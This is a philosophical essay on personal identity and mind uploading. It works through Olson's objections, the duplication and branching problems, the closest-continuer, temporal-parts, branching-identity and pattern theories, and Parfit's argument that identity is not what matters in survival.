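Ada's brain helps cause the upload's first thoughts, but one thing can shape another without becoming it. If a sculptor takes a mould from a marble head and pours bronze into it, the marble determines every detail of the bronze's shape, but the bronze is still a second head. To someone who shares Olson's view, the scanner is like the mould.

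A defender of uploading can fairly reply that immanent causation is causation within a single object. We therefore cannot tell whether the link between Ada's brain and the upload is immanent until we know whether Ada and the upload are one thing, which is the question at issue. The defender will say that they are one, and that the scanner was outside help, like a surgeon. Olson can reject this by insisting that some of Ada's matter must carry over, and Weber can reject it because his model counts old parts. Both then rely on the requirement of physical continuity, which someone who agrees with Locke will say holds for marble heads but not for people.

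Corabi and Schneider object instead that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence. Suppose Ada's scan destroys her brain on Monday evening and the program starts on Tuesday. If the upload is Ada, she stopped existing overnight and then started again. Corabi and Schneider argue that material things cannot have such gaps in their existence, so Ada cannot be uploaded. Olson shares their conclusion but says he cannot understand their argument against gaps. He suspects that if gaps are impossible, it is because of the rule that things must cause themselves to continue existing.

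Some familiar objects seem to be exceptions to the rule against gaps in existence. A watchmaker can take a watch apart, clean the pieces, and return the same watch the next day. One can say that the watch existed overnight in pieces, but it is also natural to say that there was no watch until the pieces were put back together. In any case, the technicians could avoid a gap by starting Ada's program at the instant her brain stops working. The objection about gaps would then no longer apply, but Olson's argument would be unaffected, since none of her matter would have moved.

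### Wittgenstein and his replica

Olson's *duplication problem* starts from the fact that an original differs from a copy, however good the copy is. Olson imagines that two societies have the same detailed scan of Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society wants a psychological replica to answer a long list of questions about his work. Its members don't want Wittgenstein himself, because the interrogation may be traumatic and they feel he has suffered enough. The Austrian Wittgenstein Society does want Wittgenstein himself, to attract foreign visitors.

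To get their replica, the British have to program a computer to produce a conscious person with exactly the mental properties Wittgenstein had when he was scanned. The Austrians, who want Wittgenstein himself, have to do exactly the same. If uploading moves people, what either society does is enough to bring him back, and neither could do anything differently that would give one of them the man and the other a copy. It would follow that bringing Wittgenstein back to life is no different from creating a new person who is just like him. Olson thinks there is plainly a difference. Believers in uploading need one too, since they hope to live on themselves and not merely to leave a good copy behind.

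A defender of the psychological view can answer that the British will be interrogating Wittgenstein himself, even though they intend to spare him, because the mental states of the person in their computer come from his through a reliable scan. Their intentions don't affect who that person is. Real replicas are still possible on this view. If a programmer who had never seen the scan wrote exactly the same program by coincidence, the result would match Wittgenstein without being continuous with him, like the molecule-for-molecule twin in Chalmers's example.

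This answer preserves a distinction between originals and copies, but it implies that nobody can use a good scan to make a mere copy, and that anyone who keeps such a scan can bring a dead person back at any time, even by accident. If both societies go ahead, the defender also has to account for two Wittgensteins, which is a separate difficulty. People who already think that a teletransporter is a way of travelling may accept these implications, while others will take them as a reason to side with Olson.

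Olson regards the duplication problem as a symptom of a more basic one, which is that uploading, teletransportation and Shoemaker's brain-state transfer all fail to transfer any matter from the original person. The duplication problem arises for all three, though only uploading involves a computer.

### People and the bodies that constitute them

Suppose that uploading can move Ada into a computer, and that the right program can also turn a computer itself into a person. When Ada's file ran, there would be two people, Ada, who used to be in a human body, and the computer, which already existed but could not think until then. Both would seem to remember Ada's childhood, but only Ada would remember it correctly, and neither could know which one it was. Olson finds this absurd. He concludes that anyone who thinks Ada can be uploaded has to say that no computer is ever itself a person, and that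 at best a person "inhabits" one. It would follow that Ben is not the machine that runs him either.

The *constitution view* tries to explain this inhabiting. A clay statue and the lump of clay it is made of are in the same place and consist of the same matter. But if someone squashes the clay, the lump survives and the statue doesn't, so they seem to be two things. On the constitution view, a person is related to her organism in the same way. Ada and the animal in her chair are physically indistinguishable, but the animal needs biological continuity to survive, while Ada needs psychological continuity. A statue that gets a new arm is constituted by one lump and then by another, and perhaps Ada could be constituted by an organism and then by part of a computer.

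If this is right, Ada can be a material thing without being an animal or a brain, and Olson's second premise is false of people even if it is true of organisms. Lynne Rudder Baker, who thinks a computer could have a mind, holds that organisms constitute us and that we can survive without material continuity. Olson attributes both views to Shoemaker as well.

Olson replies that the constitution view does not explain how a thing that consists entirely of matter could survive the loss of all of it at once. It only asserts that people can. Nor does it solve the duplication problem, because we still have no account of what would make a computer constitute Wittgenstein and not somebody else just like him. (He thinks that a theory on which people have temporal parts, or stages, would serve uploading better.)

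The statue analogy also fails to support so large a change, because a statue given a new arm keeps most of its clay. If a museum lost a statue in a fire and had another made from photographs, hardly anyone would say that the old statue had survived in new clay. The constitution view does show that a material person and her organism can cease to exist at different times. It doesn't settle whether she could survive without any of her old matter, which depends on the arguments about memory and causation that support the psychological view.

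### What Olson concedes about gradual uploading

Gradual uploading avoids much of this, because some of the matter stays the same at every stage. Olson notes that the usual kind of uploading, which happens all at once, lacks this material continuity. He also concedes that there seems to be no way to construct a duplication problem for the gradual kind. The British society could not obtain a replica by gradually replacing Wittgenstein's brain, since it would need Wittgenstein himself to begin with. A case with two equally good successors would also be much harder to set up.

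Olson does not think this helps transhumanists much. He doubts that anyone believes gradual uploading is possible but all-at-once uploading is not, and he finds it hard to see what could explain the difference. Weber does believe it, and he takes his explanation from Olson's own work on immanent causation, the principle Olson uses to reject the scan.

Animalists can accept part of this. Weber points out that on the standard biological view an organism can survive without its brain, so replacing Ada's brain need not end her life. But for them it matters where the new parts are. If all the devices are in her skull, Ada is an animal with an artificial brain, and she still has to eat and will grow old. If her thinking has moved by radio to a machine across the room, Ada is still the animal in the chair, and she dies when it dies, whatever happens in the machine. If Francescotti is right that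 an organism has to be at least largely organic, replacing the rest of her body would not save her either.

For someone who thinks that Ada is her brain, gradual replacement may offer more than scanning. If Weber is right that the same brain lasts throughout, the finished device was once three pounds of soft tissue, which is not true of a device made from a scan. Jonah Goldwater, another critic of uploading, denies that gradual replacement should count as uploading, but Weber thinks this is only a dispute about the word. Ada would be better off with the device than dead, whatever the procedure is called.

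### Computation that dies with its hardware

Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic even about gradual uploading, and so is Wang (2026) in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*. Wang's argument depends on the idea of mortal computation, which he takes from Ororbia and Friston. An ordinary program is *immortal* because it can run on another machine if the first one breaks, whereas a *mortal computation* depends on the particular hardware that carries it out and ends when that hardware stops. The system learns by adapting to the quirks of its own components, so nobody can extract what it has learned and install it elsewhere without loss.

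Wang thinks consciousness is a mortal computation because it shares three features with such computations. The first is *dissipation*, which means the system must keep taking in energy and giving off entropy. In deep anaesthesia and coma, the brain uses much less energy and the connections between the cortex and the thalamus break down. The second is *idiosyncrasy*. Each brain's connections and responses result from its own materials and history, and Wang connects this with the fact that every experience is an experience for a particular subject. The third is *degradability*, which means the system wears out irreversibly, as a mind does in dementia and death.

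This leads him to a dilemma about uploading. If the upload is not conscious, there is no point in its carrying on. If it is conscious, it must have these three features in its own right, so its consciousness belongs to it and not to Ada.

Wang applies the same reasoning to gradual replacement. A neuron's function depends partly on its chemistry, nearby blood vessels and the glial cells that keep its surroundings stable. A silicon device might match the neuron's signals for a while, but it probably would not match how the neuron regulates itself and deteriorates over the years. Wang allows that an exact functional substitute is metaphysically possible but thinks the laws of nature rule it out. If he is right, Chalmers's gradual procedure could not begin, because it needs devices that do exactly what the neurons did.

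He also anticipates the objection that ordinary metabolism would then kill us. He replies that in metabolism the brain repairs and maintains itself within a system that regulates the changes, whereas in uploading engineers replace that system from outside.

Two of the three features do little to separate brains from computers, because computers also use energy, give off heat and wear out. The argument against Ada's survival therefore depends mostly on idiosyncrasy. Every experience may belong to a particular subject, but that does not tell us whether Ada's experiences last year and today belong to the same one. To know that, we need an account of what makes a subject last. Wang holds that a subject lasts as long as a particular self-maintaining system does. People who hold the Wide version of the psychological view already reject that, and the comparison with mortal computation gives them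 no independent reason to accept it.

In his reply about metabolism, Wang says that the damage from replacement accumulates, and that identity breaks once the damage passes a certain boundary. Ada could then survive the first few devices, and perhaps many more. Wang does not say how to tell where the boundary is, so a patient who wanted some artificial neurons would not know when to stop.

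## When one original leaves two successors

If both of Olson's Wittgenstein societies run their copies of the scan, two people will wake up who remember writing the *Tractatus*. Many people think this possibility alone refutes uploading, whatever one believes about matter and organisms. Suppose that the scan destroys Ada's brain and that technicians then run the file on two machines, one in Leeds and one in Lyon. Each of the people who wake up has her memories, and each got them by the same route. Then:

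1. If the Leeds upload is Ada and the Lyon upload is also Ada, then the Leeds upload is the Lyon upload.
2. The Leeds upload is not the Lyon upload.
3. So they are not both Ada.

The first premise is a rule of logic about numerical identity: if x = y and x = z, then y = z. The second is very hard to deny. Perry (1972) discusses two hospital patients who might each be a man called Jones, and remarks that they are not each other, since one is lying down while the other is sitting up.

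The uploads in Leeds and Lyon have equal claims to be Ada, so it seems that neither is Ada. But the Leeds machine would have done the same thing if the Lyon machine had stayed switched off. Olson argues that if Ada can't survive when technicians run her file twice, she can hardly survive when they run it once. He calls this the *branching problem*.

Chalmers gives a related argument about a case in which the original comes through the scan unharmed. Yesterday a machine uploaded Dave. Today there are two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the old brain and body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. BioDave will naturally think of himself as Dave and of DigiDave as a copy at best. Most people would probably agree, and would say that this is why Dave's friends and belongings are still BioDave's. The argument runs:

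1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because DigiDave is the same in both cases. The only difference is what happens to a brain somewhere else. If a bus kills BioDave on his way home, it is hard to believe the accident turns DigiDave into Dave.

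Anyone who thinks Ada could survive a destructive scan has to find a mistake in each argument. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, and they disagree about what happens to Ada even in the simplest cases.

### Survival with a single successor

Parfit's Psychological Criterion requires that psychological continuity has not branched, and Shoemaker's theory includes the same condition. On this view, Ada survives if technicians run her file once. If they run it twice, she does not survive, and both uploads are new people who wrongly believe they once went to school.

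People who have no interest in uploading also need something like this condition, so it isn't just a device for saving the theory. In the standard example of *fission*, as Chalmers describes it, surgeons separate the two hemispheres of a brain and put them into different bodies, where both work well. Someone who thinks that a person goes where their brain goes would probably say that a patient could survive with only one hemisphere. She then has to say what happens to the patient when both hemispheres survive, and she can't say that he is both of the resulting people.

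Olson objects that the condition is arbitrary. Starting the machine in Lyon has no effect on the machine in Leeds, so why should it prevent Ada from surviving there? She cannot logically be both uploads, but that doesn't explain why the Lyon upload would end her existence.

The condition has an even stranger result when the scan is harmless. Suppose Ada is scanned and goes home, while a computer in the laboratory starts to run her upload. Two people are now psychologically continuous with her, so neither of them is Ada, and nobody else could be her. The condition therefore implies that she has ceased to exist, although her brain is exactly as it was. Olson adds that Martians might be scanning his brain at this moment without his knowledge. If they ran the result, he would cease to exist, even in the middle of a sentence, and a new person with his body and false memories would replace him.

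A defender can reply that "cease to exist" is misleading. An ordinary person's thoughts stop when she dies, but Ada's continue in her own head after technicians start her upload, and they continue in the upload too. The only loss is that neither successor can be called the same person as Ada. Parfit thinks this loss hardly matters, but he needs to defend that claim separately. The reply makes the result less alarming, but the view still has the odd implication that Ada's husband has come home with a new person who has never met him before.

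The obvious way to avoid this is to say that the successor who keeps Ada's matter is Ada and the upload is somebody new. Olson thinks this adds a second arbitrary condition to the first. Believers in destructive uploading hold that Ada can survive without any of her matter when she has only one successor, so they have to explain why matter determines which successor is Ada when there are two. Saying that the alternative would be implausible doesn't explain this.

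Walker raises a different objection to the non-branching view. Suppose a machine makes three replicas of a man and destroys his body. Walker argues that if none of the replicas is him, the non-branching view amounts to the bodily view, and that if exactly one is him, the choice of which one is arbitrary. This objection is unfair because defenders of the non-branching view agree with bodily theorists about the three replicas but disagree with them about a single replica, which is the case a patient deciding on an upload would normally face.

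### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory gives a more principled reason for using physical continuity to choose between successors with the same memories. On this theory, a person survives as the later being most closely related to her, provided the relation is close enough. While BioDave exists, he is Dave's closest continuer, because he has both Dave's memories and Dave's brain. If the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is the closest continuer. A closest-continuer theorist can therefore say that DigiDave is Dave after a destructive scan but not after a nondestructive one.

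The theory also has an answer to Olson's question about matter. Several relations contribute to closeness, and keeping the same brain may be one of them without being essential. If two candidates have the same memories, another relation can decide between them. We seem to judge some other things this way. Suppose a band of five breaks up, and four members keep touring with the old songs while the fifth starts again with new musicians. The four are the band. But if those four had died in a crash, the fifth member's group might reasonably have claimed to be the same band.

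The theory does less well with the Leeds and Lyon uploads. As Walker notes, it cannot choose among replicas that are equally close to the original. Presumably neither upload is then Ada, as on the non-branching view. Suppose that a fault in the Lyon file deletes Ada's memory of one visit to the dentist. The Leeds upload is then slightly closer to her, so on this theory she survives in Leeds. It seems wrong that such a small loss in Lyon should decide whether she is alive in Leeds. The theorist could treat near ties as ties, but would then have to specify how small a difference counts as a near tie.

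Chalmers mentions a more general objection, which is that the theory makes a person's survival an unacceptably *extrinsic* matter. Whether DigiDave is Dave depends on somebody other than DigiDave. The trouble is easiest to see when the rival turns up late. Chalmers considers people who have their brains preserved at a low temperature, in the hope that technicians will upload them first and revive the brain itself later. Suppose a company uploads Ada from her preserved brain in 2080 and revives the brain in 2110. In 2080 the upload is the closest thing to Ada that exists. In 2110 the revived woman is closer. Perhaps the upload was Ada for thirty years and stopped being Ada when somebody warmed up a brain, although nothing happened to the upload itself. Or perhaps it was never Ada, in which case nobody could have known this in 2080. (The non-branching view has the same difficulty with any scan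 that a laboratory keeps on file and might run again.)

A closest-continuer theorist can say that many facts about us depend on other people. For example, a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies abroad. But she is still the same woman, whereas in the case of the preserved brain, which person the upload is depends on someone else. We can perhaps accept this for bands, because we suspect that there is no deep fact about which group is the old band. People who think there is a deep fact about whether Ada is alive will want a theory on which that fact doesn't depend on a stranger.

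### Two people all along

David Lewis's answer lets Ada have two successors without either ruling out the other. It depends on the idea that people have parts in time as well as in space. Ada's left hand is a part of her, and on this view so are her childhood and her afternoon last Tuesday. Lewis and others call the short-lived parts *person stages*. For Lewis, a person is a series of stages, each psychologically connected to all the others, that isn't part of any longer series of the same kind.

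*All the World's a Stage*, by Theodore Sider, explains that Lewis takes psychological continuity to be the relation that unites the stages of a single person. Lewis therefore has to say that two people share a stage in a case of branching. Ada's stages before the scan connect with the later stages in both Leeds and Lyon, but the Leeds stages do not connect with the Lyon ones. So there are two series of stages, which overlap until the scan and separate afterwards. Olson compares them to two railway lines that use the same track for part of the way. On this account, there were two people from the start, so one person did not become two.

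Lecture notes on Lewis's paper, which share its title, *Survival and Identity*, show how this avoids the contradiction. Identity is transitive, but the relation between stages of one person is not. A stage from Ada's childhood belongs to one person with a Leeds stage and to another person with a Lyon stage, but no person includes both the Leeds stage and the Lyon stage. The shared part does not count as a third person, because it is only a piece of the two longer series. The notes also distinguish identity from *identity at a time*. Two people are identical at a time if they share their stage at that time. If we count by this looser relation, there is one person in the laboratory before the scan.

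The first premise of Chalmers's argument is then false, because "Dave" always named two people, BioDave and DigiDave, whom nobody could yet tell apart. The view also gives an answer to the British and Austrian societies. Olson points out that the computer would contain the current stage of two beings, one born in 1889 and the other only just begun. If the first counts as a person, the society has brought back Wittgenstein, and if the second does, it has made a replica. On this view, which of them counts depends only on how we use the word "person".

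One objection is that events after the scan affect how many people there were before it. If the Lyon laboratory never runs the file, only one person signed Ada's consent form, the one who wakes up in Leeds. If Lyon runs a hundred copies, a hundred and one people signed it. If the Lyon machine breaks down after an hour, one of the two people who signed had a day to live and the other had many years, though they shared every thought they had at the time. When Ada thought "I hope I wake up in Leeds", the hope was about two people and came true for one of them. These results are peculiar but not contradictory. A defender can say that before the scan the two had no way of thinking about themselves separately, and that the most they could hope for together was that at least one of them would live.

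Olson's main objection is to the use of temporal parts to defend uploading. Philosophers who believe in temporal parts usually hold that any objects together make up a larger object. If so, something consists of Ada's stages until midnight and her husband's stages afterwards, and it thinks and remembers. But if Ada were going to be shot at dawn, this thing's survival would not comfort her. By the same principle, some conscious being starts in Ada's body and ends in a computer, but that doesn't show that the being is a person. Olson suggests that it is one only if its earlier stages have a selfish reason to care about the later ones.

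He tests this by imagining that kidnappers will scan his brain without harming it and run the upload. They will then torture either the upload or the human being who has his body, with equal suffering, and they let him choose which. If uploading preserves what we care about in our own future, he ought to be indifferent. He says he would far rather they tortured the upload, even if he were completely selfish. Similarly, he would worry much less if he thought the kidnappers might scan him from a distance tonight and torture the upload than if he thought they might torture the man who wakes up in his bed.

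Most readers will probably share these reactions. But on Lewis's view, two people are making the choice, and the one who will become the upload is agreeing to his own torture. The upload would remember agreeing, and might think he had made a terrible mistake about who he was. Someone who already accepts Lewis's view can therefore treat Olson's preference as a bias toward the familiar body, and Olson admits that he could be wrong about where his interests lie. The case does show that temporal parts alone don't establish that Ada can survive a scan. They only explain how she could have two successors if the scan preserves the right relation.

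In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, Walker rejects Lewis's account, which he calls "multiple occupancy". He thinks we can allow branching without supposing that two people were there beforehand.

### Continuing in both branches

Some philosophers hold that Ada was one person before the scan and continues in both successors after it, a view they call *branching identity*. Wiley (2023) defends this view in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* by examining why it seems so obvious that the original stays behind.

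The usual argument is that if you were awake during a nondestructive scan, you would keep looking out of the same eyes in the same room and notice nothing, so the scan would have failed to move you. Wiley thinks this is circular, because it uses "you" for the person with the old body before showing which person is you. Without that word, we can say that one person sees the same room as before and thinks the scan has failed, while another finds himself in a computer and thinks it has worked. We need a reason to believe the first and ignore the second.

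An unbroken view of the room is not a good reason to favor one successor over the other. A child who falls asleep in the car and wakes up in bed is still the same child. A virtual-reality headset can instantly change where you seem to be, and even which body you seem to have, while you are awake. Wiley concludes that we can learn nothing about who people are from what they seem to see. He suggests that branching might be a "metaphysical mitosis", in which one thing divides evenly into two and neither has a better claim to descend from the original.

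He is right about the circularity, but it undermines only one argument for preferring the original. An animalist would say that BioDave is Dave because he is the same organism, and that argument doesn't rely on the original's first-person perspective.

Defenders of branching identity also offer an argument based on switching. Suppose control can switch between Ada's brain and a set of artificial neurons every thirty milliseconds, too fast for her to notice. If only the biological brain carried her consciousness, one person would keep ending and another beginning in less time than it takes to have a single experience, although nobody could report any difference. They find this absurd and conclude that her consciousness continues in either system, and so in both if both run at once. The argument has the same weakness as the predictions about what uploaded friends will say, because the system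 would report no change whether or not it was still Ada.

The logical problem remains, of course. If both successors are numerically identical to Ada, they are identical to each other. Supporters of branching identity therefore usually say that philosophers should drop numerical identity and talk about the continuation of consciousness, which can hold between one earlier mind and two later ones. In the most exact version, a mind continues an earlier one if it has at least half of that mind's psychological structure. (The threshold of half comes from patients who keep only one hemisphere and still seem to be themselves.)

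That version of branching identity is consistent, but it is hard to tell apart from Parfit's earlier account of fission, in which the original is not identical to either successor but has a special relation to both. Chalmers suggests calling this relation survival, so that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. He considers this the optimist's best reply to the argument from nondestructive uploading, though it raises uncomfortable questions about whether the two have the same rights. Critics of branching identity see no advantage in it over Parfit's account. The comparison with mitosis seems to support them, because biologists say that a cell divides into two other cells, not that the parent cell is each of its daughters.

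A supporter of branching identity may answer that a patient doesn't care about the logic of "is" and only wants to know whether she will wake up in the computer. Branching identity lets her doctor say yes, but he must also say that she will wake up in her own bed, and that the two women who wake up will be different people. If she asks which of them she should expect to be, he has nothing to add.

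### People as patterns

The last answer is that the Leeds upload and the Lyon upload are two copies of one person, just as two volumes can be copies of the same novel. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on future technology, points out that our bodies constantly exchange matter with their surroundings but keep their organisation, and he suggests that a person is this persisting pattern. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly identifies a person with the organisation of information that runs her body's control system.

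Olson explains that this helps only if Ada *is* the pattern. It isn't enough that she *has* one, since any organism does. A pattern in this sense is a *universal*, something that many objects can have at once, as many flowers can be the same shade of red. If Ada is a universal, branching is no longer a problem. The same pattern is present in Leeds and in Lyon, though the two computers are separate objects, just as two copies of *Moby-Dick* are separate stacks of paper. The two Wittgenstein societies are not a problem either, because both would have the man born in 1889.

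Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that anyone who believes in uploading is committed to something like this. As a child he couldn't understand how his father's fax machine sent a sheet of paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. The answer is that the machine never sent the paper. It sent instructions, and another machine used them to mark a different sheet. Put as an argument, his view is roughly this:

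1. To upload something is to send information from one place to another, where a machine uses it to make a duplicate.
2. A particular material object cannot travel in this way. It stays where it was, and only the information in it turns up at the other end.
3. So a mind can be uploaded only if it is the information, which is *abstract* and can exist in many copies, and not the brain that stores it.

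Goldwater compares a novelist with a painter. A novelist will not mind much if a fire destroys the first copy of her book, as long as other copies remain. A painter whose canvas burns will not feel better if somebody has a good photograph of it. Uploading can save Ada only if she is more like the novel than the painting.

Goldwater thinks this rules out the usual psychological theories as well as the biological ones. When Locke's prince moves into the cobbler's body, his soul carries his memories with it. A scanner copies the memories and leaves behind whatever held them. If people are particular things, the result is a duplicate set of memories in someone else. Goldwater also denies that temporal parts would help, because the early stages of a trout and the late stages of a turkey may make up one object without the trout having turned into a turkey.

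A defender of the Wide version of the psychological view will reject Goldwater's second premise for people, just as she rejected Olson's claim that a material thing needs material continuity. She can say that Ada is a particular person whose later mental states must depend reliably on her earlier ones, and that a scanner is one way to arrange this. Goldwater's comparison with paper won't persuade her, because she never thought that people were like paper. But he does show that she can't simply cite files and faxes as examples of things that move by copying, because those things can have many copies at once and, on her view, Ada cannot.

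Goldwater does not say whether minds are abstract, but Walker does, up to a point. He starts from Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If a page contains the word "the" twenty times, it has twenty *tokens* of a single *type*. According to the usual argument against branching, several replicas are not numerically identical to one another, and personal identity requires numerical identity, so not all the replicas can preserve the person. Walker tries the same argument on *Hamlet*. Shakespeare's manuscript is long lost, and no two printed copies are the same object, but people all over the world read the same play. The argument fails for tokens because the play can survive without its original token, and it fails for types because the copies are all of the same type.

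Walker then applies both notions to people. He holds that bodily theories are correct about tokens and psychological theories are correct about types. If a scan destroys Ada's brain, her token is gone, but her type continues in the upload, or in both uploads if there are two. If the scan is harmless, Ada remains the same token and type, while the upload is only the same type. This explains why we think BioDave has the better claim to be Dave, without implying that DigiDave is a mere impostor. Walker admits that a person loses something when she gives up her token, but he thinks a long or greatly improved life might be worth the loss.

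Olson replies that nobody can take seriously the idea that a person is a pattern. If you move the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square itself has not changed into a circle. Ada does change when she falls asleep or loses her temper, and she thinks, which a pattern, being a universal, could not do. Olson also asks which pattern she would be. Her body has countless patterns at any moment, including the position of her limbs and the movement of food through her gut, and something would have to make just one of them conscious. He doesn't object to calling Ada a particular *instance* of a pattern, but every object is an instance of some pattern, so this doesn't explain how she could get into a computer.

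Goldwater thinks a defender of uploading can respond to each of these points. When an author revises a book, arguably the book itself changes and not just one copy of it. Even if abstract things can't strictly do anything, the bodies that carry them can, so we might say that Ada runs or thinks in the way that a believer in souls says "I ran for the bus" when only her body ran. It is hard to say which pattern Ada is, but it is equally hard to say exactly which atoms belong to a person. Parfit suggested that it would be wrong to love a type as one loves a person. Goldwater answers that people love symphonies, not only particular performances, and that if we are all types, nobody is at a disadvantage.

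The reply about revised books raises another difficulty. If two editors revised two copies of a novel in different ways for thirty years, it would no longer be clear that the copies were one book. In the same way, the Leeds upload might become a nun and the Lyon upload a convinced atheist. If they are still one person, that person both believes and doesn't believe in God. Wiley, who also thinks of identity as a type, says that two tokens come to belong to different types as soon as their states diverge. But Ada's state changed every day of her life, and she did not become a new person each time.

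So the pattern has to be loose enough to include a girl of ten and a woman of sixty. If likeness alone decides what it includes, it will probably also include both uploads for many years, as well as Chalmers's molecule-for-molecule twin, who has no connection with Ada's past. The natural remedy is to require that later states of the pattern come from earlier ones in the right way. This excludes the twin, but it also brings back psychological continuity, which runs from Ada to both Leeds and Lyon, and with it the question of what to say when continuity branches.

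The answers compare as follows, assuming that the uploads are conscious and that a reliable scan is the right kind of cause.

| Answer | One destructive upload | One nondestructive upload | Two uploads after a destructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with a single successor | The upload is Ada | Ada no longer exists; both people are new | Ada no longer exists; both uploads are new people |
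| Closest continuer | The upload is Ada | The woman with Ada's body is Ada; the upload is new | Neither is Ada, if they are equally close to her |
| Shared stages (Lewis) | One person, first biological and then software | Two people shared a life until the scan; one is now software | Two people shared a life until the scan; there is now one in each machine |
| Branching identity | Ada continues as the upload | Ada continues in both | Ada continues in both |
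| Pattern | The pattern that is Ada now runs on a computer | One pattern with two instances | One pattern with two instances |
| Types and tokens (Walker) | Same type; the token is gone | The woman is the same type and token; the upload is only the same type | Both are the same type; the token is gone |

### The multiplicity objection

In *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025), Weber responds to the general argument that nobody can survive uploading. According to this argument, if people could survive uploading, it should be possible to make several digital versions of one person. But nobody can literally become many, so nobody can survive even a single upload. Weber replies that pessimists cannot establish that the optimist's view implies that one person could become many, and that it is plausible anyway that one of us could become several distinct people.

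An optimist can support the first part of this defence with the theories already described. A closest-continuer theorist can consistently believe that Ada survives one destructive upload and deny that she becomes two people when there are two uploads. To refute this view, the pessimist needs the further principle that Ada's survival in Leeds depends only on Ada, the Leeds upload and the connection between them. Many people find that principle attractive, and it is why the non-branching condition looks arbitrary.

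The principle is also a problem for most pessimists. Suppose a pessimist thinks that Ada would survive with her left hemisphere alone, and would equally survive with her right. If surgeons keep both alive in separate bodies, and survival depends only on Ada and the hemisphere in question, she survives twice. So this pessimist must either give up the principle, and with it the objection to uploading, or accept that a person can have two successors. Animalists can avoid the choice by denying that a person goes with a transplanted hemisphere, but then they have to reject the Transplant Intuition.

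The second part of Weber's defence is harder to assess because "become" is ambiguous. If it means "be numerically identical to", nobody can become two distinct people. Lewis avoids this problem by saying that there were two people all along, and Chalmers by saying that Dave survives as both without being identical to either. An optimist who wants to keep the ordinary thought that one Ada exists before the scan and still exists after it can't adopt either view without some revision.

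Weber's reason elsewhere for refusing the scan is that a mind needs continuing hardware, which has nothing to do with branching. If he is right about both hardware and branching, a patient who turns down destructive uploading should do so because the scanner leaves her brain behind. That a laboratory could run her file twice gives her no additional reason.

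## Whether identity is what matters in survival

Suppose that Ada's file runs in both Leeds and Lyon, and that neither upload is Ada. Parfit argues that such a person may have lost hardly anything worth keeping, though it is natural to think she has lost everything. His argument uses a case of fission that involves no scanner, so distrust of scanners is not a reason to reject it.

### The argument from division

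Parfit imagines that he is an identical triplet. His body is dying, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each has his character and seems to remember his life. Surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain without damaging it, but Parfit doesn't think this spoils the example, because its most troubling feature, the division of one consciousness into two streams, has already happened in patients whose hemispheres were surgically disconnected.

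People have survived strokes and injuries that disabled a whole hemisphere of the brain, and a patient whose entire brain was transplanted into his twin's body would presumably survive too. Parfit infers that he would survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other. If they transplanted both halves successfully, each into a different body, he couldn't be both of the people who woke up. Those two might live far apart and play tennis years later without recognising each other, and it would be absurd to say that one man was playing against himself. Nothing could make him one of them rather than the other either, so he concludes that the best description is that he is neither. Yet he would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and he argues that the success of the second can't turn that into a failure.

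Parfit (1993) reduces the argument to three lines:

1. One person cannot be identical with two different people.
2. What matters in survival need not be limited to one successor. When he divides, his relation to each of the two resulting people contains everything that matters.
3. So identity cannot be what matters.

"What matters" means whatever gives someone a reason for special concern about a future person. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines caring more about pain on future Tuesdays than on any other day, so that he would choose agony on a Wednesday over a mild ache on a Tuesday. That would be irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it more. He then asks whether the fact that a pain will be one's own is such a reason. Most people say it obviously is.

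A critic could deny the second line and say that division is as bad as death, but she would then have to accept some odd hopes. Suppose a surgeon has put one half of the patient's brain into the first brother, Jack, and a colleague is carrying the other half to the second brother, Bill. The patient will wake up in Jack's body if the colleague drops and destroys the second half, but will not wake up anywhere if both transplants succeed. Someone who cared above all about identity would therefore have to hope that the second transplant fails.

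Bernard Williams held that whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between us, and that so important a question cannot depend on a trivial fact. Parfit finds both demands plausible but argues that no plausible criterion of identity can meet both. He therefore applies them instead to *relation R*, which is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. The patient has this relation to the man in Jack's body whether or not someone drops the other half of the patient's brain.

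Division would still make some practical difference. If the patient's great ambition was to write a certain book, it would be pointless for both successors to write it, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. But one successor could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, and together they would have twice as many years. Parfit thinks these differences could make division somewhat worse or somewhat better than ordinary survival, but not nearly as bad as death.

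### What Ada has reason to care about

If R is what matters, and a scanner is the right kind of cause, Ada need not worry about whether the upload *is* her. She has about as much reason to care what happens to it as she would have to care what happens to her after an ordinary night's sleep. Parfit (1971), in *On "The importance of self-identity"*, maintains that a form of "resurrection" without bodily continuity should be considered as good as survival.

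Parfit widens the notions of memory and intention so that R does not presuppose identity. Otherwise it might, since a person can remember only her own experiences and intend only her own actions. A *quasi-memory* is an apparent memory that comes in the right way from an experience somebody had, whether or not that was the person remembering. Even if neither upload is Ada, both can quasi-remember her schooldays. Before the scan, Ada could also *quasi-intend* that the Leeds upload should travel the world and that the Lyon upload should stay with her husband. Both would inherit the plan and carry it out unless they changed their minds, and we can hope for no more from our own intentions.

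The argument from division does not show that a scanner preserves what matters. Each of the brothers' bodies contains half of a living brain, whereas Ada's upload contains none of hers. Someone could accept all three lines of the argument and hold that what matters is the continued existence of enough of one's brain, since that can branch too. Parfit defends unusual causes separately, by comparing them to artificial eyes that work as well as natural ones. His view also doesn't require the upload to be Ada. Olson (2015) quotes a later criterion of Parfit's that requires psychological continuity to have "its normal cause, enough of the same brain". By that test even a single upload is someone new, but Parfit could add that this needn't matter to Ada.

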